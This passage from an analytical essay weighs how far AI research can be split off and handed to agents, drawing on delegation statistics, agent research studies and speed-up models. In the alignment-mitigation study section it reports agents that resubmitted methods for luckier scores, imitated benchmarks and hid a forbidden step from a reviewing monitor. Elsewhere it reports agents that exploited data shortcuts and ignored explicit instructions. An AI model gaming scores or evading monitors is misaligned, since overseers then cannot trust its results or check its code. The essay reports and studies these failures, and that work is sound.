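Paleka nevertheless expects large gains, because a laboratory can leave the dark matter to people and automate the tasks around it. These tasks include turning instructions into code, running experiments and fixing minor faults, checking code for suspicious logic, spotting anomalies in data, and alerting people when a run goes wrong. They take up a lot of researchers' time, and developers can produce many scored examples of them. Laboratories can also record what their researchers type and train models to imitate it.

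Some of this would be hard to buy. The list includes learning what a researcher wants by working with that person over time, which a laboratory's own agent can do more easily than a supplier's. The recordings of researchers at work would also reveal much of what the laboratory wants to keep secret. Paleka's argument therefore supports automating research tasks inside a laboratory more than it supports outsourcing them.

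### Why laboratories have not simply hired more engineers

Another objection comes from an online exchange around the start of 2025. One participant argued that if a shortage of separable engineering work were holding back AI research, rich companies would already have hired enough competent engineers to end it. Academics and open-source developers also test many ideas at no cost to the laboratories. On this view, the real limits must be computing power and the judgement of senior researchers, so agents that supply more engineering would make little difference.

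One reply is that a faster agent could speed up work that can't be divided among more people. Suppose an experiment needs 20 fixes, and engineers discover each problem only after solving the one before. At two hours per fix, a person needs 40 working hours. Hiring nine more engineers would hardly help, because the fixes have to happen in order, but an agent that works ten times as fast would finish in four hours.

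Agents may also be cheap enough to do work that would not justify a salary. In the same exchange, another participant estimated the cost of running 50 copies of a leading model for a year. Each copy would produce 70 tokens per second for a quarter of the time and spend the rest waiting for experiments, at a price of $15 per million tokens:

50 × 70 × ¼ × 31.5 million seconds × $15 per million tokens ≈ $414,000

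That is about $8,000 per copy, excluding the cost of the text the models read. Laboratories can also start and stop copies whenever they like, which they cannot do with employees.

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, which is less than the estimate for 50 copies. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day, or at least $1.75 million a year, which is over four times that estimate. This suggests that OpenAI had far more work for agents than it had been willing to hire people to do. It does not show that this work was holding up research, since researchers will also give agents less important jobs if the agents are cheap.

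More direct evidence comes from OpenAI, where several teams used to hold sessions to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at such problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. OpenAI describes troubleshooting as a meaningful bottleneck that agents have eased. The evidence is partly anecdotal, but it counts against the idea that laboratories had already hired all the engineering help they could use.

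The third reply is that new employees need a lot of explanation. Brooks (1974) argued in *The Mythical Man Month* that large programming projects have management problems different in kind from those of small ones, because they divide the labour. He thought preserving the product's conceptual integrity mattered most. Ten people who all need to understand one another's work form 45 pairs, and 50 people form 1,225, so a laboratory might turn down another 40 good engineers even at low salaries. An agent that works for one researcher and reads the same files adds much less to this burden.

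This reply weakens the case for separation. If laboratories did not hire because explaining the work took too long, the work was not very separable, at least for people. Agents inside the laboratory can avoid much of the explanation, but an outside supplier's agents would face the same problem as the 40 engineers. The replies about speed and cost apply to both groups of agents. None of the three replies addresses the point about computing power, since agents and experiments may compete for the same chips.

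### Making tasks easier to separate

Laboratories can change how separable their work is. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, uses an example from the designer Don Norman to explain why this is difficult. Norman's old refrigerator had a single cooling unit and two controls, which appeared to set the freezer and fresh food temperatures independently. One control set how hard the unit worked and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so adjusting either one changed both temperatures.

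A laboratory makes the same mistake if it assigns data and training methods to separate teams when the best method depends on the data. Wentworth thinks good interfaces are scarce, and that this scarcity limits both cooperation between departments and the creation of new markets. On this view, finding a clean way to separate a research task may do more for outsourcing than training a better agent for it.

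Tests are one way to build such a boundary. At a software conference in November 2026, Brian Yang of OpenAI described how a team built the advertising product in ChatGPT using Codex agents, with no code written by people. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), the team used layers of tests, ran agents in sandboxes and reviewed their changes in batches. The tests let people accept code without following every step in writing it. Agents still produced sloppy code and took unsafe actions, and Yang advised others to adopt the approach gradually. People can also state the requirements of an advertising product in advance, which makes it closer to the chip routine than to the unstable run.

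Better records could help with the unstable run. Suppose the laboratory builds a system that logs every change, collects the relevant files automatically and restarts a run from any saved point. Specifying an investigation then takes 2 hours instead of 10, and checking an explanation takes 6 hours instead of 12. If nothing else changes, the total falls from 42 hours to 22, which is 18 fewer than doing the job in-house. If the system took 400 hours to build, it would save more time than that after 23 investigations. A laboratory with one unstable run a week would reach that point in less than six months, but one that trains a single large model a year may never reach it.

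The same records would help the laboratory's own engineers. If they could find the cause in 20 hours instead of 40, handing over the investigation would again take longer than doing it.

A laboratory can also do harm by treating tasks as more separate than they are. In the debate *How to partition teams to move fast?*, one participant argued that trying to separate tasks and then relying on the separation often does more harm than good. The participants disagreed partly over how much a small team gains by dividing the work correctly at the start instead of adjusting the division as it goes. Adjustment suits research better because experiments keep revealing new dependencies between tasks. Outsourcing can make adjustment harder, since changing the division of work with a supplier may require a new contract, while a manager can change it between two internal teams in one meeting.

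### Agents that read the whole project

If an agent could read and understand everything about a project, much of the work of separating tasks might become unnecessary. The laboratory could report the jump in the loss and let the agent find the logs, data and code changes. In the original example, this might reduce the time to specify the task from 10 hours to 1. The total would then be 33 hours, so handing over the investigation would save time even without a better success rate.

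Louie reports in *TAI #202* that the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models in April 2026 that can take in a million tokens at once. A codebase with a million lines, at roughly 10 tokens per line, would still be ten times too long. The agent would have to search it and choose what to read, and it might miss the file it needs. It might also not understand what it reads, and it would still lack the engineer's memory of last spring unless someone had recorded it.

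Many agents changing a project at once would still need to divide the work, even if each knew the project perfectly. One agent might change the format of a layer's values while another writes a faster routine for the old format. Their work could be incompatible even if both had read the entire project before starting. They would need either a boundary of the kind Parnas recommended or a way to tell each other about changes as they make them.

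Giving an agent access to a whole project also differs from outsourcing. A laboratory can give its own agent the full codebase and the records of past runs without sending anything outside the company. It can do something similar with a rented general model if it trusts the model's owner with whatever the model reads.

An independent specialist in unstable training runs would need the same access for each customer, including the training recipe and the records of failed experiments. A laboratory with its own capable agent would have little reason to share these. The supplier of the chip routine can sell its work more easily because it needs only a slow version of the code and a description of the chip.

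## What happens when research tasks are handed to agents?

Agents now take on research work ranging from a few hours of debugging to an entire paper. They do well when someone else has chosen the question and built a way to score the answer, and much worse when they have to judge the quality of their work themselves. But the easy and hard projects also differ in other ways, including who picks the tasks.

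### OpenAI's records of delegated tasks

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them, and groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. By this measure, agents generally became more successful between January and July 2026. But in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, a person had stepped in at least once.

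EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI used a revised method to estimate how often agents succeed with no human help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

If a researcher checks each attempt and starts again after a failure, a rise in the agent's unaided success rate from 23% to 46% cuts the average number of checks from 4.3 to 2.2. Researchers can often rescue an attempt with a remark halfway through, so the unaided rate understates how useful agents are to someone working alongside them. The unaided rate is a better guide to outsourcing, because a supplier's agent has to go back to the customer for such a remark.

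Success also depends on the kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. Monitoring may still need more supervision, because if an agent misses a fault in a training run, thousands of chips may do useless work until someone notices, whereas a laboratory can test serving code and discard the failures.

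The September figures leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. These probably include many of the vaguest requests, since it is hard to judge whether an agent succeeded at a task nobody had defined. If so, the success rates cover the more separable tasks that researchers delegated.

### How the choice of tasks affects the figures

A larger problem is that researchers delegate the tasks they expect agents to do well. Someone who has watched an agent fail to explain an unstable run will probably investigate the next one personally, and that task won't be recorded. The success rate can then rise because researchers have learned what to delegate, even if the agents haven't improved.

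The table shows how large this effect could be. It divides two-to-four-hour tasks into separable ones and entangled ones, which depend heavily on the rest of the project. In the first two rows, the months in the first column and the totals in the last column match OpenAI's. All the other figures are invented.

| | Success on separable tasks | Success on entangled tasks | Separable share of delegated tasks | Overall success |
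|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 70% | 10% | 22% | 23% |
| October, same agent but easier tasks | 70% | 10% | 60% | 46% |
| October, better agent and slightly easier tasks | 80% | 30% | 32% | 46% |

The overall rate doubles in both versions of October, but the agent improves in only one, where it becomes three times as good at entangled tasks. Grouping tasks by length does not distinguish the two versions, because a three-hour task may or may not be entangled.

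OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. They certainly assigned more work. The median researcher's agent use was worth more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, although switching to more expensive models may explain some of the increase. The new tasks may also be harder, in which case the figures understate how much the agents have improved. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had made at least one request for work that would take a skilled human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Those users are mostly outside OpenAI, but its own researchers also report delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

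One way to avoid this problem is to sample all of a laboratory's work, including tasks people kept for themselves, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each kind was.

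By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, which is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, means that a person only supervises. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the index weights tasks by the human working time they involve. Claude did not do any category of work fully autonomously.

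The two companies' figures measure different things. OpenAI's 46% is the success rate for tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% is the share of all its research work that AI leads. A company could have a high success rate and still delegate very little. Anthropic's method accounts for the selection of tasks, but it relies on Claude to rate Claude's contribution, and a systematic error in those ratings would affect the whole index.

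OpenAI also asked 101 researchers in a survey what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", or careless machine-made output.

The interviews also suggest that agents are starting to contribute ideas. The Rundown AI reports that researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for pre-training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Such credit is hard to divide, since a person may have asked the question that led to the insight and recognised that the answer mattered.

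### Time horizons on self-contained tasks

METR avoids the selection problem by giving models a fixed set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

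The horizon has since begun to grow faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, so a laboratory cannot leave it alone for 27 hours and rely on the result. If a project needed three such tasks in a row and nobody checked the work in between, all three would succeed only one time in eight.

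The tasks are also separated from any larger project before the agent sees them. Someone has already written the instructions, collected the materials and decided what counts as success. The test therefore measures the chance of success in the handover formula, but not the time needed to specify the task or fit the result into other work. This leaves out little for the chip routine described earlier, but for the unstable training run it leaves out 18 of the engineer's 42 hours. Even an agent with a very long horizon might not reduce those hours.

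The human completion times have a similar limitation. METR's testers have relevant skills but need time to understand unfamiliar code. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might finish a 27-hour task in a day. Because time horizons compare an agent with a skilled newcomer, they are more informative about replacing an outside contractor than about replacing an experienced team member.

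### A research problem with one score

A longer project is easier to hand to agents if a program can score every result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave agents a research problem of this kind, about how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small model stands in for the human supervisor. It labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. The agents have to find a training method that makes the larger model perform as well as if all the labels had been correct.

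The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the small teacher is right 60% of the time, and the larger student would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 67% recovers 7/30 of the 30-point gap, or about 0.23, and one that brings it to 89% recovers 29/30, or about 0.97.

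Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, and computing and model use cost about $18,000. Their task was not quite the same as the researchers', since they could also invent new methods. Even so, they made a lot of progress on a problem that researchers consider open, and some of their successful approaches were ones the team had expected to fail.

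The agents worked in separate sandboxes but shared findings and code. They improved faster and ended with a better result when each was given a short instruction to start in a different research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon converged on a few approaches, much like the model that Si and colleagues trained to propose ideas. Detailed workflows written by people tended to make the agents do worse.

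This project did well on three of the four questions about separability. The agents could work with the materials in their sandboxes, a program checked each result, and the goal could be expressed as one number. However, specifying the goal took substantial human effort. Wen and colleagues chose models with a large enough gap between them, built separate test sets and removed patterns that would give away the labels.

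The agents could still exploit patterns in the data. On a set of mathematics problems, they discovered that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On a set of programming problems, they grouped the solutions by which language model had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Both tricks raise the score without using the weak teacher, so they don't help with supervising a more capable system. The team therefore let the agents optimise only on the chat data and used the mathematics and programming problems to test whether the methods worked elsewhere.

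In those tests, the best method the agents had found also worked on mathematics and code, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on code. The team then tried one of the other leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, so a better adaptation might have worked. Either way, adapting the method to the production system became a new research problem that people had to take on.

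### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar approach to ten known faults in language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring.

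Every fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how far the method had closed the gap between the original score and a perfect one, as a percentage, and then took the geometric mean of these percentages. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, instead of the ordinary average of 50%. Agents therefore had to improve on all the benchmarks. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

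The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the weak-to-strong study provides, though these models were still small.

In one early attempt at a realistic scale, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 do the research needed to adapt an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the adapted model came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. The test covered only those faults, so it does not show that the adapted model is as safe as the released one.

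The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented the ideas faithfully, trained each model three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours.

The people had a serious disadvantage because they could not see a result and try again. Their 30 ideas covered seven faults, or about four per fault, while the agents proposed between 44 and 221 methods for each fault. If both groups had equally good ideas, with scores that followed the same bell curve, the best of four would be about 1 standard deviation above the average and the best of 150 about 2.6. The agents could therefore win by a wide margin just by making more attempts, even without learning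 from earlier ones.

A laboratory may not care why the agents won if attempts are cheap enough. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips, while one researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours. Chen and colleagues treat their result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents try many methods, and people refine the promising ones.

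Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, although assigned directions helped in the weak-to-strong study. In that study, nine agents each started in a different place, so the directions may have helped by keeping the agents apart, regardless of how good each direction was. Here, a whole run started from one idea, and all the runs had access to the same survey of earlier research. The agents in this later study also ran on a newer model, which may have needed less guidance.

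Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of the agents' attempts and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. The rate is low compared with the 57% of runs in which Prasad and colleagues found agents exploiting planted shortcuts, but in Chen's study the agents could not access the test data, and a monitor had to approve their code before every run. When only the highest score counts, one undetected cheat in 160 attempts can still produce a false winner if it scores higher than every honest method.

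### Separating experimental design from coding

In both Anthropic studies, the same agent chose the experiments and wrote the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits these jobs between two agents, a fairly direct test of whether they can be separated. One agent, the Researcher, decides what to try and describes it in words. The other, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code and cannot run experiments.

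Jaffe and Sherburn built eight tasks on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist harmful requests. They tested 20 language models as the Researcher and always used Claude Opus 4.8 as the Coder. Each Researcher had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours overall. They also recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to play the Researcher under the same conditions. The Coder was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

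The study measures experimental taste by how little computing a Researcher needs:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score ÷ model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

If the best expert on a task reaches a score in 40 hours and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 across eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were so few tasks. Each Opus 5.5 run cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 1.68 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse, but its interval extended below 1, so it may be no faster than the experts.

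The multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two rates can differ this much because progress on a task usually slows over time. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.98 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that is just 0.02 better throughout reaches 1.00 after 20 hours instead of 40, which gives it a multiplier of 2. When the expert's curve is nearly flat, a small gain in quality lets a model match the expert with much less computing. This helps a laboratory that only wants to match the expert, but one that wants a much better result should give more weight to the final scores.

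Jaffe and Sherburn's most relevant finding on separability comes from a comparison with an ordinary setup, where a single agent does everything. They found no evidence that dividing the work made models show less taste. Sending a written description and getting back a report seems to have conveyed enough information for these tasks, although a programmer who wrote the experiment might have noticed things in the code that were left out of the report.

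So two different firms could, in principle, supply the Researcher and the Coder. But each task in *TasteVal* starts with its own instructions, data and scoring program, not with years of changes to a shared codebase. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each task, and chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify. They also gave the Researcher another agent that it could ask about the Coder's progress. In a large training system, the Coder might have to ask which of several similar components the Researcher meant, or warn that the experiment would interfere with someone else's.

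The result also shows that how well models do depends heavily on how research taste is defined. In *TASTE*, models did little better than chance at choosing between two research proposals, while in *TasteVal* the best model beat experts at choosing experiments. The models in *TASTE* had to judge an idea before anyone had tested it, whereas those in *TasteVal* could run an experiment, learn from it and change course. An agent may therefore be able to investigate a question well even if it cannot judge whether the question is worth investigating.

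### Questions without a score

In July 2026, a team led by researchers at Princeton University, with members from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested agents on research with no fixed score. They called their method a shadow evaluation because an agent works on the same question as a study people have already completed. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers wrote down the main questions from their work. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use to investigate the questions and write their own papers. Since the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training.

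The human authors reviewed the agents' two papers and firmly rejected both. The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents had proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that.

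Each agent finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent and hours left before the deadline. The agents had reviewed their own drafts and found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. They responded by adding caveats to their findings, where a researcher might have run a better experiment or looked for a different approach. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring, how often to review their work and how long the paper could be.

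In the scored projects, an agent whose method closes only 5% of the gap on a benchmark can tell from that number that it should try something else. An unconvincing argument in a paper produces no such number, so the agent has to decide whether the idea is wrong, the experiment was too weak or the question needs changing. Each calls for a different next step.

Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had spent months developing. The team leaders disclosed that they were already known for their views on self-improving AI, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. After reading the logs, some of these collaborators thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had become attached to early conclusions and could no longer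 make use of criticism. The harness may also have contributed to these problems, since it affects how an agent keeps track of its goals, budget and earlier findings.

METR found a similar weakness on a smaller task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is particularly important for the division of labour proposed by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic, who expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without exploiting them. If agents are poor at that too, each new scored project will need people to set it up.

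### What researchers expected in 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI asked eight AI researchers how far AI would automate their work over the following five years. They disagreed widely about the pace, but all expected the change to come mainly from automating engineering tasks, such as writing and debugging code. Two expected agents to be carrying out experiments described in ordinary language by about 2029. One of the more sceptical researchers considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

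The researchers were right about where automation would start. Six of the eight said that AI would automate a substantial share of their working hours if it could implement well-defined experiments and fix difficult bugs on its own. Six also doubted that AI would reach that level soon. The pace has been closer to what the two most optimistic researchers expected, or faster, since the Coder in *TasteVal* was already turning descriptions into experiments in 2026.

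Some of the obstacles they listed have held up better than others. One researcher's example of open-ended planning that would be hard to automate was an agent working out for itself how to raise a model's score on some measure from 75% to 80%. Agents in both Anthropic studies now do this kind of work. Planning no longer seems to be the hard part when the agent has a target number, and the shadow evaluations suggest that the difficulty is now in questions without one.

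Another worry was reliability, because when an agent reports that a new architecture failed, the researcher may not know whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake. The agents in the shadow evaluations had the same problem with their own tests, which were poor and led them to reject promising directions. A third concern was novelty, especially finding methods that work only at very large scale and would look useless on a small model. None of the scored projects could find such a method, because they all depended on small, quick experiments.

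### Other differences between the projects

Across these studies, agents need less help when people have defined more of what counts as success. This fits the idea that separability limits what a laboratory can hand over, but the studies were not designed to test that idea, and several other factors vary along with how success is defined.

The tasks are judged by different standards. A method for reducing deception counts as a success if it improves a benchmark score, while a paper has to satisfy experts who have worked on the same question for months. Many competent people might also fail to satisfy them. Giving outside researchers the same two questions and six days, then mixing their papers with the agents' before the reviewers read them, would help test this.

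The number of attempts also differed. The agents in Anthropic's August study could submit a method, see its score and try again more than a hundred times, while each agent in the shadow evaluations delivered one paper. If reviewers had rejected the first draft and the agent had written 50 more, the best might have been acceptable. The obstacle would then be the cost of expert reviews, not the agent's ability to do open-ended work. A buyer who outsourced the work would still have to pay for those reviews.

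The studies also used different models. Wen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, Chen and colleagues mainly used Opus 4.8, and the best result in *TasteVal* came from Opus 5.5. A failure in July 2026 may be weak evidence about the models of December. The weakness in judgement still appeared, though, in METR's results on AI-designed evaluations, published in late November.

Outsiders also have few ways to check evidence from inside the companies. When METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Delegation records would best show which research tasks are separable, but they also reveal what a laboratory is working on, so laboratories have good reason to keep them secret.

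## How much faster would research go if the work could be divided?

Suppose agents take over tasks that make up 80% of a laboratory's research time, and do them 20 times as fast. The research as a whole goes only about 4.2 times as fast, because people still need just as long for the other 20%. This calculation uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If agents speed up a share f of the work by a factor S, the overall speed-up is

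1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ S)

In the example, the schedule shrinks to 0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 20 = 0.24 of its original length. Even infinitely fast agents could speed up the work at most 5-fold (1 ÷ 0.20). Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the rule to science in general and calculates that speeding up 40% of the work 90-fold would make the whole only 65.5% faster.

The formula leaves out the handover work. If people spend another 5% of the original time on it, the schedule shrinks to 29% of its original length and the speed-up falls to about 3.4. The table shows the overall speed-up for other amounts of handover work, assuming agents are 20 times as fast as people.

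| Handover time, as a share of the original schedule | Agents do 80% of the work | Agents do 95% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| 2% | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| 5% | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 5.1 |

Handover time matters more as agents do more of the work, because less other human work remains. It also affects whether to delegate internally or outsource. Suppose agents do 95% of the work, and handover takes 2% of the original time with the laboratory's own agents and 10% with an outside supplier's. Even if the supplier's agents were infinitely fast, the speed-up would be only 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10), or 6.7, compared with 8.5 for the laboratory's own agents.

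### Tasks that agents cannot replace

Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs its tasks in the same proportions. But if coding were very cheap, a laboratory might test ten variants of an idea instead of having a senior researcher spend a week choosing one. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, so that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if σ is below 1, and at 0 they are useful only in fixed proportions.

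Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this idea to calculate a laboratory's research capacity, R:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI labour measured in equivalent human researchers, and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do. The table shows research capacity when AI can do 80% of the tasks, as a multiple of what the people could achieve alone.

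| AI labour compared with human labour | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Complements (σ = 0.61) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.0 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| 100 times | 5.0 | 32.5 | 88.2 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 52.1 | 825.5 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 62.0 | Unlimited |

If research tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the ceiling on the speedup is the same as under Amdahl's law. If the tasks are complements, the ceiling is (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), so adding agents eventually stops helping unless they can also do more kinds of task. If the tasks are substitutes, there is no ceiling.

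Tadepalli treats research tasks as complements and uses 0.61 as the main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between them. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research, so the estimate comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, and Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. The ceiling is extremely sensitive to the elasticity and to the share of tasks AI can do. At 0.61, raising that share from 80% to 92% lifts the ceiling from 62 to about 650, so any particular ceiling deserves little weight in a forecast. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise concludes that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

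### When computing power is the bottleneck

Even if agents could do every research task, they would still need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used a similar formula to ask whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They collected data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

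They got opposite answers depending on how they measured research computing. When they measured it in total operations, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. When they counted how many experiments close to the size of the leading models a company could afford, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that computing and labour must be used in fixed proportions.

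Suppose a laboratory multiplies its research labour by 100 without adding chips, and the formula weights both inputs equally. Its effective research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but does not rise if the elasticity is zero.

The answers differ because computing became cheaper while experiments grew larger. The price of a single operation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if computing could replace labour. But the leading models grew so fast that an experiment at close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent more on such experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

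The data cannot show which measure is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company spent a third as much computing on research as on training. A different constant ratio would not change their estimates, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

The dispute is about whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they do, researchers can save computing power by designing small experiments more cleverly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but that a small experiment may reveal little about a much larger model. Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025) makes a related point about innovation in general.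 If ideas succeed or fail at random, greater intelligence doesn't help and only testing matters, but if there are patterns in what works, a good thinker can skip many tests.

### From a speed-up to an acceleration

The agents in the calculations so far do not improve. But in AI research, a faster algorithm lets a laboratory run more agents on the same chips, and those agents may find further improvements. These improvements may or may not come fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

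Researchers measure the returns to research by r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If agents do all the research and their effective number grows in proportion to efficiency, r determines whether progress speeds up. Each doubling of total research requires twice as much work as the last. When r is 1.2, there are 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as many agents to do that work, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. When r is 0.8, there are only about 1.7 times as many, so it takes 15% longer. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

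Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If research were fully automated, r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. They list reasons this might not happen, including a shortage of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can last three months or more.

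Tadepalli gets a lower estimate, because the efficiency of AI systems grew about 2.5-fold a year while the research staff behind it grew about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, with an uncertainty range of 0.45 to 2.52. In this analysis, a self-sustaining acceleration also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, which historical trends suggest is more likely. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the input ranges chosen.

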